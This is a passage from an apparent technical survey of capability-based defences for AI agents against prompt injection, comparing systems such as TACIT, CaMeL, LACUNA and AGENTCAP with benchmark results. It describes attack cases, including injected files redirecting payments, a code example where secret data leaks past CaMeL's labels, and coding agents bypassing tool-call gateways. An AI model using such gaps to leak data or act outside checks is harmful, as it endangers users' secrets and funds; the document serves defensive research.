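WebAssembly avoids much of the taming problem because it never had a large library to tame. It is a portable format for compiled programs, and a program in this format can calculate but can't affect anything outside its own memory except through functions that its host supplies. WASI, its system interface, supplies functions for files. Dana could run a summarising program with this command:

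```
wasmtime --dir=/invoices summarise.wasm
```

The host, Wasmtime, opens the invoice folder before the program starts. As in Capsicum, the program can open files only by a path inside a folder it already holds, so it can't reach the payroll. The standard library translates ordinary paths into this form, so many C programs need few changes. Programs that start other programs are harder to convert, because WASI has no general way to start another program.

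The host still has to enforce the limit correctly. In 2024 Wasmtime's developers fixed a flaw in how it handled Windows file names that refer to devices. Wasmtime had blocked `COM1` but not `COM¹`, with a raised digit, which Windows treats as the same device. The Node.js documentation warns that its WASI implementation lacks the full file protection some others provide and shouldn't be relied on to run untrusted code.

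Cloudflare Workers, a service for running customers' code, applies the same idea to online resources. Most hosting services give a program its passwords and access keys as text in environment variables. A Worker's environment can contain live objects, which Cloudflare calls bindings:

```
env.INVOICES.get("march.txt")
```

Whoever deploys the Worker decides which storage area `INVOICES` refers to. The code can use that area but never sees a key, so it can't print one in a log or send one to an attacker. A binding is therefore close to an object capability. An ordinary Worker also has a global `fetch()` function that can contact any public server, so it starts with some authority beyond its bindings.

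Many customers' Workers share a process, which keeps them cheap to run but means data can leak between them through timing. In 2021 Martin Schwarzl and colleagues, who included a Cloudflare engineer, used a Spectre attack to read one Worker's memory from another at about 120 bits an hour. Their remedy was to move Workers that behave suspiciously into separate processes.

Both kinds of runtime now run software for agents. Microsoft's Wassette, released in August 2025, lets agents use tools compiled to WebAssembly, which have no access to files or the network until someone grants it. A month later Cloudflare introduced Code Mode, in which a model writes a short program instead of making tool calls one at a time. The program runs in a fresh sandbox with `fetch()` switched off and can reach the outside only through bindings. Cloudflare says the sandbox starts in a few milliseconds, so the harness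 can discard it after one use.

### Accounts on other people's servers

Like an operating system, a language or runtime can control which code can reach Dana's mail connection, but not which requests the mail service accepts over it. The evaluations of NodeShield and of LavaMoat's design cover access to functions, files and the network from inside one program, so they provide no evidence about rights over a remote account.

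References can cross the network if the software at both ends supports them. Waterken applications could send one another references over the web. Cloudflare's Cap'n Web, released in September 2025, does something similar for JavaScript. When one program passes an object to another, the recipient gets a stand-in for it, and calls to the stand-in travel back to the original. A mail service that used Cap'n Web could give Dana's agent an object whose only function was to send a message to one accountant. The service has to offer that object, so Dana's harness can't impose the restriction at the service on its own.

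## Can agents do their work in code that holds only granted references?

When a model acts by writing short programs, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, the harness can give each program only the references its task needs, as a capability language does with an untrusted package. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this for agents that write their actions in the programming language Scala.

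TACIT is a server that existing agents can connect to through MCP, a common protocol for tools. The agent sends it Scala code, which the compiler checks before it runs. If the check fails, the agent receives the compiler's error messages and can try again. Code that passes can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library. The protection depends on the compiler, the library and the software that runs the code, so it should hold even if an attacker fully controls the model.

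### Types that list references

A type normally describes a piece of data, for example as text or a whole number. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, also records in each type which capabilities a value can reach. Suppose `f` is a reference to a file. A function that takes some text and writes it to that file has this type:

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function accepts text (`String`) and returns nothing useful (`Unit`). Its capture set, `{f}`, lists what it can reach. A pure function, such as one of type `String -> String`, has no capture set, so it can turn one text into another but can't write to a file, send a message or print anything.

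Dana's agent could read an invoice like this:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") { folder =>
    folder.access("march.txt").read()
}
```

The library creates a reference to the invoice folder, lends it to the code in braces, and cancels it when that code finishes. If the code asks for a file outside the folder, the library refuses while the program is running. The invoice's text can leave the block because it is plain data, but the reference can't. Suppose the agent tries to keep access for later:

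```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") { folder =>
    () => folder.access("april.txt").read()
}
```

This block would return a function that reads the April invoice whenever somebody calls it. The function's type would need `folder` in its capture set, but `folder` has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. Dana can use a forwarder to cut off access that a program has kept, but when the access should end with a block of code, the compiler can prevent the program from keeping it.

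TACIT can also let an agent work on a document without showing it to the model. Files in folders that the user marks as classified come in a wrapper called `Classified`:

```
val contract = readClassified("contract.txt")
val length = contract.map(text => text.length)
```

The `map` operation accepts only pure functions, and it applies the function to the contract and wraps the result again. If the function tried to save the text to a file, that file would appear in its capture set and the compiler would reject the function. It couldn't open a new file either, because `requestFileSystem` requires a capability. If the agent prints the result, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the contents. For work that needs a language model, such as a summary, the library can pass the document to a trusted model on the user's machine and wrap the answer.

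To make this reliable, TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids features such as reflection and unchecked type conversions, which could hide a capability from the compiler. Covert channels such as timing remain possible. Programs that the agent starts, such as `git`, aren't Scala, so TACIT can check only whether the command is on an approved list. Odersky and colleagues also recommend using a sandbox.

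### Testing whether secrets leak

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or falsely claimed authority to see them. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the `Classified` wrapper and once without it.

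With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was secure in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 tasks in which the user wanted the secrets. The injections succeeded only three times in 240 unprotected trials, so the test gives more evidence about hostile users than about hostile documents.

The wrapper didn't stop the models from doing useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The large difference for Sonnet may be an artifact of the set-up, since without the wrapper it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

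Only the wrapper changed between the two modes, and the agent could open the secret folder in both. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of tracking information, not of withholding a reference to the folder. The wrapper does rely on withholding references from a smaller piece of code, a pure function, which can't leak the text because it holds nothing to leak it through. But running the agent under an account with no permission to read the folder would also have defeated all 11 malicious requests. The agent would have failed only at tasks that required the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report.

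### Testing whether models can write the code

Scala is much less common than Python in models' training data, and capture checking is rarer still. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls to find out whether this rarity makes agents perform worse. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub.

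| Test | Model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

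The gains on τ²-bench range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute them to clearer descriptions of what each tool returns and to the compiler's error messages, rather than to the limits on access. On SWE-bench Lite, TACIT solved about five fewer problems.

Mistakes in the Scala code caused little extra work. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs on τ²-bench needed a retry, usually just one, and the compiler takes less than a second to check a typical program. The shared library is about 1,000 lines long. Every new set of tools also needs a description in Scala, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and the shop.

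These results show that models can write typed code, but they don't show that models can work with narrow rights. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, takes a reservation number as text, so the agent can name any reservation. The benchmark didn't test an agent that held a reference to just one customer's reservation.

### CaMeL puts labels on data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also has a model write code. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose Dana asks an agent to find the accountant's address in the office chat and send the accountant a message:

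1. A "privileged" model reads Dana's request, but not the chat, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and fetches the chat.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

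An attacker who plants instructions in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the chat. The attacker can still change the address, but the policy can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

A CaMeL label doesn't grant access to anything, so it isn't a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. The design does withhold references in one place, since the quarantined model has no tools. Because the planner writes the plan in advance, it must know exactly what each tool returns before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and describes adding it as a modest, one-time job.

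The policies can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the material agents read. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 task runs with one model and 34 with another when the policies were off, but 18 with each when they were on. Some banking tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, for example by paying a bill described in a file, and a strict policy forbids that.

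The policies stopped few additional attacks. With them off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with them on, none did. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the plan would never include. Fixing the plan in advance usually defeats these attacks without the policies. If Dana asks for a list of recent payments, for example, the plan has no step that sends money.

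The exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to run. This made the agent the kind of confused deputy that Leslie described.

Labels are also easy to lose. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string. Another gap involves code that doesn't run. Suppose the balance is secret:

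```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > limit: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the limit, `low` becomes false and CaMeL labels it secret. The next assignment then doesn't run, so CaMeL never labels `rich`. The program can use `rich` as if it were public, and the outsider gets the email. If the balance is below the limit, no email goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is above or below the limit.

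CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it starts. CaMeL's policies each apply to a single tool call, so they can't easily express a rule that every ticket an agent opens must eventually be closed or passed to a person. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches it for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planner can repair the plan before the agent acts.

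### LACUNA fills gaps in a running program

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a project by largely the same team as TACIT, let a model write parts of the program that runs the agent. The programmer leaves a gap and states what should go there:

```
val summary: String = agent("summarise the March invoice")
```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there. The code must produce text, and it can use only the names available at that point. With capture checking on, those names are also the code's permissions. If the surrounding block has a reference to the invoice folder but none to the network, the new code can read invoices but can't send them over the network. The new code can contain further gaps, and the compiler checks the code that fills them in the same way.

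The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A Python agent might have subtracted the money before discovering the error, and then subtracted it again on the next attempt.

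LACUNA also makes `Classified` documents easier to work with. Under TACIT, the agent has not seen the contract when it writes the function that processes it. LACUNA lets the agent leave a gap in that function, and a trusted local model fills the gap once it has the text. The compiler still requires the code that fills the gap to be pure.

LACUNA's results on ordinary tasks are weaker than TACIT's. Across 392 tasks from τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. This 14-point loss is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and tool calls 33.2%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code that DeepSeek wrote for the retail tasks. For Gemini, the share ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecoms, where most of its turns achieved nothing. Even with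 the compiler's checks, the agent needs a model that can write good code.

### Withheld references and tracked information

The TACIT and LACUNA developers tested both systems in AgentDojo's four simulated settings and compared the results with CaMeL's published ones. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed, and the bottom row shows the number of successful attacks in roughly 1,900 trials of each system.

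| Model and setting | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini-high, office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
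| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Successful attacks, both models | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The attack that succeeded against TACIT did no real damage. An attacker had praised a different hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

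Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's usefulness comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for the banking tasks, but with o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed far more of the office and Slack tasks. CaMeL needs a separate planner and its own interpreter, while TACIT works with an ordinary agent that reads each result before deciding what to do next.

LACUNA comes closest to testing the effect of withholding references, because Zhao and colleagues gave each agent only the capabilities its task required. They point out that an attacker can still get the model to misuse a capability the task needs. CaMeL's result comes from both a plan fixed in advance and labels on data. When Garby and colleagues reran it, the plan provided most of the protection, and the labels caused most of the lost work.

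*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system written in Haskell that keeps these methods apart more clearly. Like TACIT, ELBA checks an agent's code before running it. It can withhold references by having a program open files through an unforgeable `Path` value, which the program can narrow from a folder to one file but can't make from text. ELBA can also track where data came from. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may add only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns it as a `Trusted` value, which the agent's code can't create, and the function that writes the bibliography accepts only `Trusted` values.

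ELBA's third method is to label secret and untrusted data, much as CaMeL does, and this also had a drawback. According to Garby and colleagues, ELBA resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, but it completed only 8 of 21 tasks with the policies on, down from 15 without them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Many of the tasks required sending data to places that no secure policy would allow.

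None of these comparisons includes an agent with ordinary tools and an equally narrow account. For a banking task, that account could only see one statement and pay one person. The published tables for TACIT and LACUNA also don't show how often the attacks succeed against the same models without protection. Narrow rights in any form, or the models' own resistance to attack, may therefore explain some of the results. AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly easy to resist, because they are written in advance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences.

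### Mechanised proofs

Within its assumptions, a proof can cover attacks that no benchmark contains. *Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the guarantees about types and effects hold in a small language with capture checking. The paper also repairs a gap in Scala's standard library. `Try` runs code and stores any error for later. Its type used to mark the stored result as holding no capabilities, although opening the result could raise the error again, which requires a capability. The new type includes that capability.

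The proof covers a simplified language, not the Scala compiler or TACIT's library. Odersky and colleagues say they would need a further proof to show that safe mode provides its promised guarantees. For now, TACIT's users also have to trust that the library's roughly 1,000 lines are correct.

Garby and colleagues went further by proving theorems about the interpreter that runs their agent. In their language, LLMbda, every value carries a label, as in CaMeL. They proved that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, even when a model writes some of the code, except that a program could still reveal something by never finishing. The planner can mark an untrusted value as acceptable to act on, but only before the agent reads anything from outside.

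Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking task runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both failures involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file. The agent did what the user had permitted. Forbidding such exceptions blocked this attack but, with one model, reduced completed runs from 36 to 30.

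Dongol used a proof assistant to study a simpler defence, which takes references away during the task. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn from an imaginary agent that follows the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. The main theorem is that an agent is secure under any plan if, when it first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently revokes every tool an injection could call.

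The timing is crucial because if the agent reads an email, then a password, and only then loses its ability to send messages, it can follow an instruction in the email and send the password first. The theorem also assumes that each injection causes only one call, and that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers leaks but not other damage, such as an unwanted payment.

This defence would protect Dana's invoices but would prevent the agent from sending the summary, which it writes after reading them. Dana could instead approve each message before it goes out. Dongol shows that approving the use of the mail tool isn't enough, because an injected call can use up the approval first and send something else. If Dana approves the exact text and recipient, an injected call can send only that message. An attacker who receives the agent's messages could still learn something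 from the timing. If the secret that the injection tried to send happens to match the approved text, the message arrives slightly early.

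## Do capability tokens checked at each tool call stop unauthorised actions?

TACIT and CaMeL need a model that acts by writing programs, but most agents make one tool call at a time. For these agents, a system can treat each proposed call as a request and issue a capability for that call alone. *AGENTCAP*, a paper from Virginia Tech, tested this design on about 2,000 prompt injections in November 2026. The system stopped most of them with little loss of useful work. The tokens may account for little of this result, though, because the system also applies a detailed policy and checks where each call's arguments came from.

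### One payment, step by step

Suppose Dana asks an agent to pay the landlord and gives the landlord's account number. Under the paper's example policy for banking, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to the payment tool, with a recipient and an amount, and declares an intent, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be suspended, the policy must cover the tool, the recipient must come from an acceptable source, and the policy must allow the declared intent. The agent also needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for reading the balance, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.
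3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Otherwise it refuses and tells the agent why.
4. The agent presents the token with the call. A separate gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still valid and unused, that it belongs to this agent, and that it matches the requested action and resource.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the payment tool.

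The token binds an agent, a session, an action, a resource, a declared intent, an expiry time and a number of calls. It also carries the trust score, the required and forbidden companion tokens, and a reference to the decision's audit record.

The token does not contain the recipient or the amount. Its resource is the account's transfers in general, so the token alone would cover a payment to anyone. The landlord gets the money because the engine checked the recipient before it issued the token, and because the gateway forwards the call that the engine approved.

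The declared intent is weak protection, because the model supplies it and a misled model can label the attacker's payment a bill. The check on the recipient is much stronger. The policy marks Dana's request as trusted and the free text of documents as untrusted, and the engine refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted text, so an invoice can't redirect the rent. But if Dana just says "pay the attached invoice", the engine will also refuse that payment, unless the supplier's account number appears in a source the policy marks as trusted, such as a list of suppliers.

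Each refusal multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One refusal lowers the default starting score of 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment again. This would slow down an attacker probing the policy, but it would also penalise an agent for an honest mistake.

### One use per token, but not per payment

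Dana could pay twice even if each token can be used only once. If the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment worked, so it asks again. None of the seven checks counts earlier tokens for the same payment, so the engine could issue a new one.

Agents often propose an action again when they are unsure whether it worked. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran 10,152 trials of this situation. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them, and in 58% of the trials where the acknowledgement was lost. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a fresh token every time.

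CapLease keeps a lasting record of the user's confirmation and counts every token issued under that confirmation against the same limit. It also sends the bank a key that stays the same across retries, so a bank that supports such keys can return the earlier result instead of paying twice.

### Results on two benchmarks

AGENTCAP's developers used all 949 attacks in AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark that hides instructions in what tools return. They ran each model with and without the system:

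| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Fall in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

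The losses in the last column amount to only three and seven of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and two and one of the 51 tasks that the developers built from InjecAgent. The checks take very little time. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, verifying it took 80, and verifying a chain of three delegations took 151.

Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others succeeded because the policies left some important arguments unprotected and some untrusted fields unlabelled. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its score of zero must partly reflect which attacks it attempted.

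The developers also compared AGENTCAP with Progent, which checks tool calls against rules but issues no tokens. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether each revision only removes permissions. If so, the revision takes effect automatically; otherwise it needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' own test with GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every revision automatically.

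In AGENTCAP's comparison, which also used GPT-4o, Progent and AGENTCAP stopped attacks about equally well, but Progent completed fewer user tasks. It completed 59.64% under attack, compared with 74.88% for AGENTCAP, and 68.04% without attacks, compared with 78.35%. *AGENTCAP* attributes the gap to Progent's generated rules, which often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated.

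That difference has little to do with capabilities. People wrote AGENTCAP's policies for each AgentDojo setting after reading the descriptions of the tools and the user tasks, whereas GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules during each run. The 15-point gap may be mainly because a person who knows the tasks writes better rules than GPT-4o.

### How far the results reach

Each figure comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. This matters more for GPT-5.4, which ran with its default random sampling.

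The hand-written policies are a bigger limitation. The developers froze them before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, which is good practice. But they knew what users would ask for, unlike a company that deploys a general assistant. Such policies are also easy to get wrong. Using their own analysis tool, the developers found that their customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because deletion required a token that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

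No attacker adapted to the defence either. An attacker who knew the policy could look for unlabelled fields, or try to get an account number into a source that the policy trusts. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) count only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood it.

The gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it, and AGENTCAP's threat model assumes that an attacker can't bypass it. A coding agent often can, because code that it runs may open a network connection or write a file without making a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues measured this in other systems by comparing each control's log with activity recorded at the operating system's kernel. In one set-up that combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway, the controls examined all seven tool calls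 in the test. The other eight actions, which included starting programs, writing files and reading credentials, took effect without any check, so tokens checked at tool calls could not have stopped them.

### What is doing the work?

AGENTCAP combines a central policy, a check on the source of each argument, a trust score and signed tokens. Its developers did not switch these off one at a time on either benchmark, so we can't tell from the headline results how much each contributes.

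In one of their smaller tests, a scripted scenario with three malicious calls, the full system blocked all three. A version that limited only the duration of access and the number of calls let calls through until it reached its limit of eight. This suggests that these limits, which a token makes easy to enforce, do not distinguish an attacker's calls from the user's.

A more general reason to doubt that the tokens mattered on AgentDojo is that the policy engine examines every call and issues a token only if it approves. If it had returned yes or no instead and kept a table of past approvals, the same calls would almost certainly have succeeded and failed. The token's signature also adds little, since the gateway still has to look up whether the token has been revoked or used.

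The check on arguments may well account for most of the protection. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor built around this check that uses no tokens. PACT gives each argument a role. A web page may supply the body of an email, whose role is "content", but not the recipient, whose role is "target". In 17 scenarios with correct labels, PACT blocked all eight attacks and allowed all nine legitimate actions. In a separate test, security fell from 100% to 80% when the researchers stopped PACT from tracking where data came from across several steps. PACT also blocked all 1,598 attack calls they took from InjecAgent.

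PACT's results on AgentDojo are less informative. It stopped every attack with the three strongest models, but those models resisted 24 to 26 of Fan and colleagues' 27 attack goals without any defence. It also completed only 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, partly because software had to guess the labels. On 20 real tools, it identified the source of a value correctly 77.4% of the time. The comparison with AGENTCAP is therefore loose, but it shows that checking the origin of arguments can stop redirected payments and messages without capabilities.

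Xu and colleagues came closest to testing the token directly. They built their protection against repeated actions in two forms. CapLease gives the program that carries out the action a signed document describing what it may do. Server Ledger keeps that description on a server and gives the program only a pointer to it. Both use the same records and rules. For each of 282 risky actions, the researchers tried replays, simultaneous requests, crashes and misuse of delegated rights, and neither form allowed a violation. They concluded that the lasting record provides the protection, whichever form the authorisation takes. They tested only for actions that happen too often, not for actions that should never happen at all.

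### Where AGENTCAP's tokens fit

AGENTCAP is closest to capabilities as rows among the four models that Miller and colleagues distinguish. A central engine decides what each agent may do and gives that agent a signed token recording the decision. The tokens are unlike keys because another agent can't use a copy. They are also not object capabilities, because the language model still writes the recipient's account number as text and the token doesn't specify whom to pay.

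Delegation shows most clearly how these tokens differ from object capabilities. An agent can pass a token to a helper only if a central rule allows its type of agent to delegate to the helper's type. The helper's token can expire sooner, allow fewer calls and permit less further delegation, but it must cover the same action and resource. A supervising agent that can make transfers therefore can't give a helper a token for paying only the landlord. In an object-capability system, it could wrap its own reference so that the helper could pay only the landlord.

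Within these rules, the tokens limit how delegated rights can be used. In scripted tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session. The two benchmarks don't test these limits because they involve only a single agent.

### Three neighbouring designs

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that gives each agent process a set of capabilities for particular files, code repositories and remote services. Besides requiring a capability, the runtime checks that each action falls within a ceiling set for the task, fits the budget and satisfies a policy or a human approver. A further check controls where information can go, so an agent with permission to push code to a remote repository still can't push a file marked as secret. Each capability names its holder, and an explicit denial overrides a permission. Both features are more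 typical of access control lists than of object capabilities.

In a test of 33 scripted tasks, the runtime allowed all 119 authorised actions, and no unauthorised action took effect. A version that asked for confirmation but did not check resources allowed 20 unauthorised actions. Zhang also removed parts of the system one at a time. One unauthorised action occurred when child processes could inherit rights without narrowing them, and two occurred when processes no longer had separate areas of memory. Zhang did not test a version that removed only the capabilities.

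*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) focuses on keeping passwords and keys away from the model. A local program called a broker holds the secret, and the agent gets a handle for a narrow use of it, such as sending one type of request to one address. The handle is closer to an object capability than AGENTCAP's token is, because it fixes the destination as well as granting access. But the handle works only in the session that requested it, so an agent can't pass it on.

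When prompted for the key to a web service, both comparison systems revealed it every time and CapSeal, as expected, never did. Jin and colleagues also tested whether agents could use a secret outside its permitted scope. No system allowed this, including the two without CapSeal, so the test can't show whether CapSeal's handles prevent misuse.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is the design most like an access control list. It lets a user grant permissions over a tree of resources, such as permission to read the calendar for June 2026. The agent holds no tokens itself, so when it makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A compares them with those the user has granted. In one demonstration, an agent that could read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web browser, where AC4A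 hides the parts of a page the agent isn't allowed to see.

An AC4A permission can be narrower than an AGENTCAP token. In AC4A, a user can allow an agent to book only flight DL 1847, while AGENTCAP's payment token covers transfers to anyone and relies on a separate check for the recipient. How finely a system divides up rights doesn't depend on whether it stores them in a list or a token.

AC4A's permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later use the same permission to delete another event on the same date. The permissions also can't yet include conditions such as a purchase price under $200. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game and a flight booking but don't test it against a set of attacks, so its security can't be compared with AGENTCAP's.

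| System | What the agent presents with a call | What decides the call | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | A signed token for one kind of action | A central policy and the source of the arguments | About 2,000 attacks on each of two models |
| Agent libOS | Nothing; the runtime looks up the process's capabilities | Those capabilities, the task's ceiling, approvals and information labels | 33 scripted tasks |
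| CapSeal | A handle that works in one session | The broker's policy and the handle's fixed scope | Tests of leaked keys |
| AC4A | Nothing | The permissions the user has granted | Two case studies |

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares capabilities with an access control list that grants the same rights. To do that, researchers could run the same model on the same tasks and attacks with four arrangements:

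1. A service account with the rights for all of the agent's jobs.
2. A new account for each run, with only the rights that the task needs.
3. Signed tokens for exactly those rights.
4. References for exactly those rights, with no field in which the model could name a different file or recipient.

Comparing the service account with the per-run account would measure the value of a finer policy. Comparing the per-run account with tokens would show whether the form of the permission matters, and comparing tokens with references would show the benefit of combining the permission with the choice of resource. The researchers would need to run every arrangement with and without a check on where arguments came from, because that check could hide the other effects.

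The results would depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The last three arrangements should all block an attack that only involves actions outside the agent's rights. They are more likely to differ when one run has rights for different purposes (as when Dana's agent both writes a summary and updates a ledger) or when an agent hands part of its work to a helper. AgentDojo has no helpers, so the researchers would have to add them.

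They would also need repeated runs, attackers who know which arrangement they face, and policies written by people who haven't seen the test tasks. Recording how long each policy took to write would be useful too, because if the narrow arrangements turned out equally secure, a company could reasonably choose the one that is easiest to configure correctly.

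## What does it take to add capabilities to identity-based services?

Suppose Dana decides to give the invoice agent two references. The online storage service that holds the invoices and the email provider that sends the summary both recognise only accounts. A small business can't persuade either company to change, so somebody has to build the references on top of Dana's ordinary login.

Services check identity partly because anyone can type the names of their resources, such as paths, email addresses and booking numbers. When a program acts for a user, the service usually expects an OAuth token with scopes, which are short labels for kinds of action. Most scopes are broad. Gmail has one for reading all of a user's mail and another for sending mail, but none for writing to a single address. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give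 it access to the calendar's whole interface, so the agent could also read or change other events.

Deville argues in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* that OAuth in practice lets software impersonate the user instead of giving it limited authority of its own. That may be acceptable for an application while someone is using it, but an agent can keep working long after the user has left.

### A proxy for the invoice run

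Dana can put a proxy between the agent and the two services. The proxy holds the login and offers the agent two small objects:

```
make_folder_reader(storage_login, folder):
    files = empty list
    return new object with
        list():
            files = storage_login.ordinary_files_in(folder)
            return the names of files, numbered
        read(n):
            if there is no file n: fail
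            return the text of storage_login.download(files[n])

make_mailer(mail_login, address):
    return new object with
        send(subject, body):
            if subject contains a line break: fail
            mail_login.send(to = address, subject, body)
```

The run then works like this:

1. Dana signs in to both services and the proxy stores the tokens. It asks for the narrowest scopes available, which here are reading files and sending mail.
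2. Dana picks the invoice folder and the accountant in a window that the agent can't control. The proxy records the folder's permanent identifier and the accountant's address.
3. The proxy makes the two objects, and the harness adds them to the run's table of references. The model sees only their labels and operations.
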